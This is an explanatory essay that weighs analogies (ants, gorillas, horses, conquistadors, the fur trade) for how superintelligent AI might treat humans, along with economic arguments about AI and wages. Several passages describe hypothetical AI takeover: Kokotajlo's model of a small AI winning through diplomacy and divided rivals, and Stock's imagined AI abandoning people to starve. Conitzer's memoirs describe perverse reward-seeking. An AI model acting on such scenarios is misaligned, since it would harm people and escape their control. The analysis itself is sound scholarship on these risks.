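Grace disagrees with the obvious explanation, which is that ants have nothing we want and that if they did we could take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, dig a tunnel for a water pipe without anyone tearing up the garden, and check whether the foundations of a house are rotting. Farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. They could also leave our kitchens. We can't get much of this by force, because force can only kill an ant.

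Grace estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises that to $5 to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass in a few weeks, which she puts at about 70 grams a day. She guesses that this is more than the weight of the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. The ants would then clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These are very rough guesses, but the ants would still be a bargain if the figures were off by a factor of several.

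According to Grace, the deal can't happen because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. A simple message would be enough to start, such as an offer to leave a plate of honey in the garden if they all leave the house. AI systems can communicate with people, so the main reason we don't trade with ants would not apply to them. Even if a superintelligence had thoughts we couldn't follow, the two sides would need to share only enough ideas to make a bargain.

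Grace acknowledges a weakness in her argument. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. We would then be worth less to AI than talking ants would be to us, and she wonders whether AI might still want to trade with ants after it had lost interest in trading with us. She replies that an AI could become very powerful well before it could do everything people do, which would leave us some niche work for a while. Whether trade can benefit even a party that is worse at everything is a question of comparative advantage, which is covered under the horse analogy.

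Another difficulty is that communication makes threats possible as well as offers. One of Grace's examples of a useful message to ants is that we won't kill them if they go somewhere else. Nobody can force an ant to clean a pipe, but people have forced other people to do all kinds of work, and language helped them do it. A shared language gives a stronger party more to gain from leaving us alive, but no reason to pay us fairly.

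People might also strike a bargain while AI is still weak enough to need them, for example by giving help now in return for a share of the future. They would need a way to tell whether the AI's promise was sincere, and a way to enforce it once they had nothing left to offer. Grace has refuted the line about ants as an argument against trade, but whether AI would have reason to trade with us and keep to the terms depends on facts about AI that we can't learn from ants.

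### Humans in the service of ants

Even if a superintelligence wanted to do what we asked, we might not know what to ask for. No human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a thought experiment in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have somehow "aligned" humans, meaning that humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. He tells the story through the memoirs of several such humans, each living under a different arrangement.

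In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near. They do these jobs well and never learn anything else. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans have no idea what is wrong, and it hardly occurs to them that they should do something about it.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, and release them beside the ants in order to spear them, which gets some ants eaten. AI researchers are familiar with this kind of failure, in which a system rewarded for a result may find a perverse way to produce it. Their examples are usually ones that people could have foreseen, whereas Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

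An obvious remedy is to permit only actions that the ants can recognise. In the fifth memoir, the humans follow that rule after identifying a fungus that is killing the ants. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but the rule forbids using an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

By the seventh memoir, humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences concludes that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer about what ants would want, since an ant that could grasp the question would be a very different creature. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on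 its own view of what is good for ants.

Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment would not be good enough for an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He suspects that researchers working on them often have a less advanced AI in mind, perhaps one far better than people at some things but not at everything, and he thinks the work may be valuable for that case. He doesn't think aligning the more advanced AI is hopeless, but he expects researchers to need answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong that an AI could discover for itself.

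He uses the analogy only to ask whether we would be happy with the result. He says the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, because humans and ants both evolved, while people make AI. He doesn't explain how ants could have gained such influence, or discuss whether anyone could align AI in the matching ways. He also doesn't argue that AI deserves its freedom, though readers may well feel sorry for the humans in his stories.

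For that purpose, it matters whether some options would be as far beyond us as a drug is beyond an ant. Conitzer thinks this is likely, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But people can ask for things they don't understand. A patient who knows no chemistry can ask a doctor to cure an infection, to stop if the side effects are bad, and to explain what those effects might be. No ant can make a request as general as "protect us from dangers we can't see". Being able to make such requests gives us a way around the rule in the fifth memoir, but it moves us towards the situation in the seventh, because somebody would have to decide what a broad request means in circumstances its author never imagined.

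### What gorillas and ants never did

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* objects to the gorilla problem on the grounds that people design AI systems, train them and choose which ones to keep, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. Humans and gorillas are both products of natural selection, which tends to favour selfishness and aggression, but developers select AI systems for being helpful and harmless. Dog breeding would therefore be a better comparison, because breeders have removed most of the wolf's aggression by controlling which animals reproduce.

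Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagrees. According to Human Progress, he argues that competition between companies and between armies amounts to natural selection, and will favour selfish AI whatever individual developers want. Human Progress replies that people still decide which systems to build and release. That reply was more convincing for GPT-4, its main example, than it is now that Claude models lead some of Anthropic's AI research, even under human supervision. A breeder who lets the dogs help choose the next litter has less control over the result. Human Progress also admits that breeding works imperfectly. After thousands of years of selection for docility, dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle still struggle when someone tries to kill them.

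This disagreement is about what AI will want, and it doesn't affect the gorilla problem's conclusion. Even if a superintelligence were friendly and people lived well because of it, they would still depend on its wishes. The difference does change how much people can do about that dependence. The gorilla's ancestors couldn't influence what humans became or decide whether they would exist, but people can choose what kind of AI to build, how much power to give it, and whether to build it at all, so they can act on Russell's warning.

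Language is a second large difference, and it matters most for the ant analogy. Developers train today's language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models have human words for harm, promises, fairness and disease. Humans have never had anything like this from ants. This shared language supports Grace's view that people and AI could at least discuss a bargain, and it should make our requests easier to interpret than those of Conitzer's ants. It helps us much less in understanding AI, because an AI trained on our writing may understand us very well and still have plans we can't follow.

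## Horses and human workers

Mountain gorillas owe part of their recovery to the tourists who pay to see them, but working horses depended much more on being useful to people. People bred, fed and housed them mainly for their labour, so the number of horses closely followed the demand for horse work. In the United States, that number grew for most of a century while engineers kept inventing labour-saving machines, then collapsed in about forty years. Economists disagree about whether the growth or the collapse is the better guide to what AI will do to human workers.

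### The American horse, 1840 to 1960

The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), puts the number of American horses at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. It therefore grew more than sixfold during the decades in which Americans built their railways. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives figures for the decline, with mules included:

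| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

The population fell 88% from 1915 to 1960. Writers often quote 85%, and they date the peak anywhere from 1910 to 1920, partly because some count mules or animals in towns and others don't. A wartime newspaper item, *Show Less Horses*, puts the peak for horses alone at 21.4 million in 1915, and the peak for mules ten years later. Horses disappeared from towns first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports about 3.45 million horses outside farms in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925.

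Earlier machines had helped horses by making their work more valuable. An economist's history of the working horse, posted on an online forum, gives two English examples. On the canals that spread from about 1750, a horse could tow about 50 times what it could pull in a cart. Cheap transport led people to move far more goods, though some observers had expected carriers to need far fewer horses. Railways later replaced horses on long journeys. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But railways also created short-distance work for horses, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

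The tractor at first looked like another machine of this kind. Olmstead and Rhode describe the petrol tractors of the 1900s as behemoths, useful for ploughing but unable to weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. Farmers could read in a 1915 sales booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. Engineers then removed the remaining obstacles to replacing horses one at a time. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops, and by 1940 this type made up 85% of tractor sales. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling and let farmers drive them between scattered fields.

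Farmers kept using horses for decades after tractors could do most of the horses' work. In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Judging the horse's prospects by how many farms still used horses would have been far too optimistic.

The cost of upkeep also matters, because a horse is worth keeping only if its work pays for it. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year. As tractors replaced horses, demand for feed fell, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Cheaper feed slowed the decline but didn't stop it, probably because feed was only part of the cost. Farmers also had to look after the animals, and tractors didn't make that labor cheaper. According to USDA figures cited by Olmstead and Rhode, American farmers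 still spent 792 million hours looking after their horses and mules in 1944, or more than 60 hours per animal. Csorba found that by 1956, two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules for field work did so on fewer than ten days a year.

Demand for horse labour determined the number of horses because owners decided which animals to breed. In 1940 the number of horses sent to slaughter equalled only 6% of the decline in the farm herd, so most of the decline must have come from animals that died and were not replaced. People, by contrast, decide for themselves whether to have children, even if no employer needs more workers. The horse record is therefore evidence about jobs and pay. Using it to forecast how many people will exist requires the further assumption that people without work will have no other means of living, such as property or public support.

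### Leontief's warning

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief (1979) used the replacement of horses by tractors to show how peculiar the usual measure of labour productivity is. In a 1983 passage reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He therefore forecast that the role of people as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish", as the role of horses in farming had diminished and then ended. Edwards (2026) points out in *Humans could go the way of horses* that the title phrase is a later abridgement.

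Leontief knew that earlier warnings of this kind had not come true, and in 1982 he had explained why he thought computers were different. He wrote that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, while computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as factories (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next, and when it passed 10% in 1982, the forecast seemed to be coming true. But the long rise stopped there, and unemployment has mostly been far lower since. Inflation-adjusted median wages did not fall as he feared, though by one common measure they were barely above their 1979 level in 2025.

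For the next forty years, computers affected people roughly as railways had affected horses, taking over some tasks and making others more valuable. Albrecht reports that workers receive 67% of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software, and 55% in those that buy the least. This suggests that heavy use of computers has not driven people out. It doesn't prove that software raised labour's share, because industries that employ many office workers may simply buy more software.

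Leontief's failed prediction is evidence against claims to know when machines will replace people. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a machine able to do everything people do would replace them, since no such machine existed in the early 1980s. Similarly, in 1900 an accurate list of the past century's mistaken warnings about the end of the horse would have been useless for predicting the next sixty years.

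The same difficulty affects forecasts based on past automation. In January 2026, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours in the United States. Edwards reports that they also expect AI to raise labour productivity by 15% and displace 6–7% of jobs over the period in which firms adopt it. At its peak, the increase in unemployment would be about 0.6 percentage points, or about a million people. Far more people than that would lose their jobs, which implies that most of them would find other work fairly quickly. The analysts note that only 40% of workers today are in occupations that existed 85 years ago.

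Briggs and Dong obtained the figure for lost jobs from the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses. This is a reasonable way to estimate what happens if AI resembles earlier technology, but it can't show whether AI will. The estimate also does not cover a system that could do the new jobs as well.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists reply to the horse comparison with the principle of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it, even if it is worse at making everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues relied on this principle in 2015 when they argued that most workers would still have useful tasks, however capable robots became. The numbers here are invented:

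| | Good A in an hour | Good B in an hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at making both goods, A and B, but the person gives up less A for each B, so she should make B. Suppose the AI alone spends half an hour on each good and makes 50 A and 25 B. If the person works for an hour and makes 2 B, the AI has to make only 23. That takes it 0.46 hours, and in the remaining 0.54 hours it makes 54 A. Together they produce as much B as the AI did alone and 4 more A, so her work is useful and trade between them continues.

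Comparative advantage determines which good she should make, but her pay depends on the price of the machine that could make it instead. The AI could make the 2 B she makes in an hour in 0.04 hours. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, nobody has a reason to pay her more than $0.04 an hour. If a shortage of computer chips raised the price of an AI-hour to $1,000, she could earn up to $40 an hour. If an AI-hour cost 10 cents, she would earn less than half a cent.

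Whether she can live on $0.04 an hour depends on prices. The AI makes 100 units of A for $1, so each unit costs $0.01 and her hourly wage buys 4. Working alone, she would have made 1 unit in an hour. If these two goods were the only ones, the AI would have made her four times richer, measured in A.

She gets into trouble only if she needs something that AI doesn't make cheaper. Suppose food and shelter cost her $20 a day because data centres compete for the same land and energy. She earns $0.32 for eight hours of work, so the subsistence wage, the pay that just covers what a worker needs to live, would be more than sixty times what she can earn. She could go back to feeding herself only if she still had land to do it on.

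A horse could still have a comparative advantage in some farm task but cost more to keep than its work was worth, so the farmer was better off without it.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, reaches a conclusion close to Leontief's without relying on horses. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy, in which the sign ^ marks a power:

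output = A × L^a × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K the amount of capital (such as factories and roads), and A the level of technology. The exponents a and b are less than 1, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before unless capital or technology grows too. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds.

Barnett then supposes that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work. Running more of it has the same effect as adding workers. The effect on wages depends on the rest of the economy. In an invented example, a is two-thirds and b is one-third. If AGI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level. If capital also grows by a factor of 1,000, the wage doesn't change.

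This second result is less comforting once land is included, because nobody can make more of it. If labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital cuts the wage by half, because the same land has to serve them all. Better technology could make up the loss, and since the Industrial Revolution it has done so easily. Epoch AI expects this to continue for many years, perhaps well after AGI is in wide use. Barnett is more pessimistic about the very long run, because technology can't improve without limit. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

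When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the labor of those who remain becomes more valuable. AGI removes that floor if machines can do the same work with less energy than a human body needs, because firms can then keep running them even when the wage for that work is too low for a human to live on.

Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds can't be calculated from the model, which doesn't predict when AGI will arrive or how fast technology will improve. The model does show that no law of economics rules out wages falling that low.

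### Why people might do better than horses

The best-known reply to the horse comparison is Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025). Tabarrok accepts that horses had some comparative advantage and lost their jobs anyway, but he gives several reasons to expect a different result for people.

One difference is that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. An AI that does the work of ten programmers is a perfect substitute, in the technical sense, only if it also does the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did. AI is far ahead of people in some tasks and only slightly ahead, or behind, in others, so people and AI can each specialise.

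This argument is weaker than it looks, because even an imperfect substitute can push wages very low. In the invented example, the AI is 100 times better than the person at making A but only 25 times better at making B, and her hour is still worth at most $0.04. Engines were also imperfect substitutes for horses. As Tabarrok's critics pointed out, a horse can find its own food, heal its own injuries, reproduce and get home without a driver, but these abilities didn't keep horses in work. Tabarrok concedes that specialisation doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the goods workers make could become so abundant that prices fall faster than workers' output rises.

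His point about tools is better. Unlike horses, people have repeatedly taken up the machines that replaced their old work and become more productive with them. Farmers, for example, drive tractors, and they still make a living even though food has become very cheap, because each of them now produces so much more of it. If AI speeds up invention, some of the inventions will be tools for people. But an advanced AI could use those tools too, and at some point the person using them may add nothing.

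People also own property and spend money. Horses had no income, so they could not create demand for one another's work as farms grew richer. Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and to spend part of what they earn on goods and services that other people provide. This argument depends on people owning the systems. Whether someone can live on property instead of wages is also a separate question from what their labour is worth.

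The most common objection to Tabarrok is that firms can copy AI workers. In the textbook account of comparative advantage, the number of workers on each side is fixed. One commenter estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, and about 20 minutes to start up a new AI worker. If an AI could do a job slightly more cheaply than a person, a firm could start another AI to do it instead of taking one away from more valuable work. In the earlier example, copying pushes the price of an AI-hour down towards the cost of running the machine.

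Copying software is nearly free, but each copy needs a computer and electricity to run. While chips and power stations are scarce, an hour of AI work can sell for far more than it costs to run, and people can earn a good living doing work that the limited supply of AI can't cover. How long that lasts depends on how quickly companies can build hardware compared with how quickly demand for AI grows, and it can't be worked out from the horse comparison or the principle of comparative advantage.

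### How fast tools for people would have to improve

Tabarrok and Barnett agree that technology could keep wages up, so it would help to know how much technology that would take. An economist sketched a small model of this in a forum comment. It has not been through peer review, but anyone can check the algebra:

output = H × L^α × K₁^(1−α) + R × K₂

The first part is what people produce with K₁ of capital, such as machinery and buildings. The second is what K₂ of capital produces as robots that work without people. H measures how good the technology for helping people is, and R measures how good the robots are.

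1. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, until both uses earn the same: (1−α) × H × (L ÷ K₁)^α = R.
2. Rearranging this shows that the capital behind each worker, K₁ ÷ L, is proportional to (H ÷ R)^(1/α). When robots improve faster than the tools people use, investors give each worker less to work with.
3. The wage is what one more worker adds: α × H × (K₁ ÷ L)^(1−α). Putting in the result of step 2 makes it proportional to H^(1/α) ÷ R^((1−α)/α).
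4. This stays constant if H grows at 1−α times the rate of R.

The derivation is correct. Economists usually take 1−α to be about a third, so to keep wages from falling, technology that helps people has to improve about a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If robots improve by 10% a year, tools for people have to improve by about 3.3%. If the tools improve by only 2%, wages fall by nearly 2% a year and halve in less than 40 years.

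Farmers did what the second step describes when they stopped investing in equipment that made horses more productive, because the same money achieved more when spent on equipment for tractors. According to Csorba, American farms had about 2.6 million horse-drawn mowers in 1941 and only 355,000 in 1956. The horse-drawn machines that remained were usually older than the tractor-drawn ones and could do less.

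The model has no land, so it leaves out Barnett's main reason for long-run pessimism. It also has only one kind of good, and nobody cares whether a human or a robot made it, so the model leaves out the main reason for optimism too. It is most useful for showing that wages depend on a race between two kinds of technology, and that people can keep their wages without winning the race, as long as they don't fall too far behind.

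### What people would still pay people to do

Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would fall to zero, as he thinks the horse comparison implies, only if every dollar went to something with no human work anywhere in its supply chain. A cup of coffee, for example, takes the work of a barista, a roaster, a lorry driver and a farmer. When AI makes one product cheaper, its customers spend the money they save on something else. In 1929 most American consumer spending went on goods. As goods became cheaper, people spent more on health care, education and restaurants, and about two-thirds of spending now goes on services. Workers receive a larger share of the value of services than of goods.

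Albrecht illustrates this by supposing that AI completely takes over 85% of the economy. If the remaining 15% of spending goes on things whose value is at least 30% human labour, then workers receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two numbers he assumed. If 5% of spending went on such things, the figure would be 1.5%.

A small share of a very large economy can still be a lot of money. If labour's share fell from about 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold for total pay to stay the same. It might grow by more than that, and then average pay would rise even though nearly all income went to the owners of machines. But average pay could rise without most workers earning more, since a few famous singers might earn most of the 4.5%.

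Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in the surviving 15%. Albrecht's list includes surgery, skilled trades and elder care as well as live performance and therapy. Patients want a surgeon because they want to get better, and a robot that operated more safely would satisfy most of them. At a concert, though, the human performer is part of what the audience pays for. The economist Philip Trammell calls such things "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). The entire arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of American output today, and its wages come to less than 0.6%.

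Trammell begins with the case for optimism. Suppose machines can produce ten times as much enjoyment as human services ever could, but people eventually have enough of what machines make. Doubling their cars and clothes again adds almost nothing. Human services stay scarce because the number of people is limited, so consumers spend a growing share of their income on these services. In his example, labour's share of income approaches 100%, even though nobody needs human labour to live well.

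He then explains why he doesn't expect this to happen. Other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, will compete for the same money. People may never have enough of some things that machines provide, such as extra years of life. Enjoying a human service also takes time. A passenger who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free, just as most people wouldn't return to slow, bumpy horses. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, an evening at a human concert would mean giving up something better.

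Albrecht answers with evidence about what people want now. In experiments he cites, people valued a work of art more when they learned that others couldn't have it, by 44% if a human had made it and 21% if AI had. He also cites research that attributes over three-quarters of the historical shift towards services to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changing prices. This is good evidence that today's consumers like human service, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI offers things nobody has tried yet.

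Trammell is less pessimistic about wages than Barnett is. Forethought distinguishes labour's share of income from what a worker can buy, and points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, even though other countries produce far more than Italy does. Trammell thinks wages might well rise as labour's share falls, but he doesn't rule out wages falling to zero.

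### Servants, caretakers and companions

In all of these arguments the customers are people, but others imagine a future in which AI is the employer. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of us. He points out that people already work long hours, cheaply, to build data centres, make chips and mine rare earths. A superintelligence that wanted this work done could let us carry on and believe that it was our own idea.

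People do these jobs today because other people pay them. So Stock has shown that AI can't currently grow without human workers, but not that an AI would choose to keep them. He then imagines, without endorsing it, how an AI that had tired of us might behave. It would wait a century while people built robots to run the factories and trained them to do everything else, then switch itself off and let a helpless population starve. The plan works only because people are unnecessary by then, so it returns to Samuel Butler's limit, the day when machines can reproduce without help.

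A related suggestion from online discussions is that AI would keep some people as caretakers in case a disaster disabled the machines. Human bodies and computers fail for different reasons, so a human crew could be a useful backup. Critics reply that sealed backup machines might be more reliable. They also argue that an AI would want obedient caretakers, but that caretakers would be valuable in an emergency because they could improvise. Even if the suggestion is right, it doesn't explain why an AI would keep eight billion people rather than just a crew.

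Some horses survived the tractor. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that they remain because people like them, and that a collapse of the human population on the same scale would be the worst event in human history. If people cannot stay useful to a superintelligence, it argues, they will survive only if it cares about them in particular, which it says is unlikely if companies race to build one. The argument assumes that people would have only the protections horses had, usefulness and affection. People also have laws, property and some influence over how AI is built, though each of these could fail.

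The claim about affection is right for today's horses, but less so for those of the 1950s. In 1956 about 85% of the horses and mules on American farms still did at least one day of farm work a year. Kilby dates the horse population's low point to the 1950s and reports an industry estimate that it had recovered to 9.2 million by 2003, when most horses were companions or used for sport and recreation. A 2015 USDA survey found that most places with horses had fewer than ten animals and kept them mainly for personal use.

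Horses regained about a third of their peak numbers after almost everyone had stopped needing them. This happened because millions of Americans could afford to keep them for pleasure. Those owners chose how many to keep and which to breed, and nobody was selling them an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun to ride.

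## Conquered peoples, retirees and shareholders

People, unlike gorillas and horses, can sign treaties, own shares and vote, so cases in which both the stronger and the weaker party are human give some idea of how well such protections hold. Some weaker groups have lost almost everything, as the Aztecs did within two and a half years of Hernán Cortés's landing. Other people live comfortably for decades without working, on what others produce.

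### Three conquests as precedents

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three European conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without godlike powers. He was answering a simple picture of takeover, in which an AI starts out in one laboratory with hardly any money and has to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. His three commanders also started with very little:

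| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire, 1519–21 | Inca empire, 1532–72 | Ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some of the Inca generals | Yes, and crucial to his success |
| Epidemic | Broke out during the war | Under way when he arrived | Played no part |
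| Technical lead | Steel, horses, gunpowder | Steel, horses, gunpowder | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |

Cortés invaded Mexico against his superiors' orders. He gained entry to Tenochtitlan, the island capital of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his landed to arrest him, he defeated it and enlisted the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. In 1521 Cortés returned with a huge army of local allies and captured the city.

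Kokotajlo doesn't think that better weapons explain all of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a commander gets people to obey him by looking like the leader others will obey, and by beating his rivals one at a time. Each victory brings him allies for the next battle.

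Applied to AI, this suggests a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, which ends with the advisers in charge. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough to win such a war. Kokotajlo concludes only that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

### Who took Tenochtitlan?

By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that attacked the city in 1521. Most of the others came from peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Tlaxcala, the most important ally, was an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. Even the Aztecs' core alliance was divided. In Texcoco, one of its three leading cities, a prince who had lost a succession dispute joined Cortés with his followers. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk cites the historian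 Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to support the view that mutually hostile peoples were looking for allies against whichever local power was strongest.

This helps explain something that puzzled Kokotajlo, which is why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' constant quarrels and prevailed. Tlaxcala's leaders more or less did so for a while. They used a small band of Spaniards to destroy their main enemy, and Tlaxcala kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. But the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. At first they left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, and direct control took much longer.

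Other readers objected that disease, which Kokotajlo had barely mentioned, was the main cause of the conquests. He replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had seized the emperor, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into a heavily defended city. Afonso succeeded without any epidemic. These are good reasons to reject the claim that Cortés walked into an empty city, but the epidemic came before the final siege and killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, a few months into his reign. Kokotajlo accepts that disease mattered more later, when it left too few Native people to hold out against European settlers.

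Kokotajlo's idea that the Spaniards were unusually cunning is harder to check, because so much of the evidence comes from them. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, Gardiner points out that the conquistadors' letters and memoirs present an exploitative project as a just war and treat the local people as childlike. Writers with that purpose had good reason to exaggerate their own cleverness. Kokotajlo said at the outset that he was not a historian, but he later read several histories and kept his opinion.

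His main point, which doesn't depend on cunning, is that a small party can win without being stronger than everyone else if the others are divided and some would rather help the newcomer than each other. If this carries over to AI, rivalry between governments or companies could be as dangerous as any new weapon. Tlaxcala's leaders made a reasonable bargain, given what they knew, but it didn't protect them once the Spaniards no longer needed their army.

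### Counting the failures

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked cases to suit his argument. He replied that his three conquerors came from one small region and took three separate empires within a generation, which would be a remarkable coincidence if their success were luck. He had also never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from the other two cases that a similar one would exist, then found it.

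That makes Afonso better evidence than an example chosen by hand, but a search for another successful conqueror could only turn up a success. Estimating how often such attempts succeed also requires counting the failures. Asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Attempts against strong states failed too. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea to rival traders, and Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese off in the early 1520s. And if Pizarro learned from Cortés, their victories are not independent.

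One clear case is enough to show that something can occasionally happen, so the way Kokotajlo chose his cases doesn't refute his claim. But it does mean nobody can use his cases to estimate how likely an AI takeover is.

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why such conquests are so rare now, when many countries have internal conflicts that a powerful outsider could exploit. The reader suggested, among other explanations, that international law or a leading power would punish the attempt. If so, third parties help keep weak countries safe, and people might likewise be safe beside an AI that could defeat them, provided that other powerful parties, human or AI, were prepared to intervene.

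### The fur trade

Europeans traded with Native Americans on a large scale for more than two centuries, though people who doubt that AI would trade with us sometimes say there was hardly any such trade. Native hunters exchanged beaver pelts and deerskins for goods such as cloth, kettles and guns. Wampum, the shell beads that coastal peoples made, was for a time legal money in Massachusetts. Colonists took much land by force or fraud, but they also bought large tracts.

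Native traders often bargained from a strong position. They knew the country and did most of the hunting, and there were few Europeans in the fur regions. Around the Great Lakes and Hudson Bay, French and British traders competed, so a hunter who disliked one side's prices could take his furs to the other. Both empires also wanted Native allies in their wars and gave presents to keep them.

Over the following decades, Native peoples lost these advantages. Once the British had beaten the French in Canada, their commanders cut back the presents, and several nations went to war in 1763 partly for that reason. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped backing Native nations against the United States, leaving those nations with no rival power to turn to. Hunters had killed so many beaver and deer that there was less to sell, and in the 1830s and 1840s hatmakers switched from beaver to silk. Meanwhile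 the number of settlers grew rapidly. Traders had wanted Native people to stay where they were and hunt, but settlers wanted their land for farms.

Trade could become a way to take that land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to the governor of the Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay. Comparative advantage explains why both sides can gain while they trade, but not what the stronger side will do when it wants the other's land more than its goods.

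Legal rights did not protect the Cherokee either. They had a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and the federal government did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. The Cherokee had no vote in the elections that produced these governments. Meanwhile, Georgia ignored their property rights and created new ones for white citizens by giving them Cherokee land in a lottery.

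### A country to retire to

The economist Robin Hanson suggests, more hopefully, that once machines are far more capable than people, choosing what kind of machines to live among will be like choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and lives on her savings. She needs her new neighbours to obey the law and respect her property, but they don't have to share her values. Hanson thinks that people could prosper if the machines kept the peace with us through the same laws they used among themselves, because robbing us would then weaken rules they all relied on.

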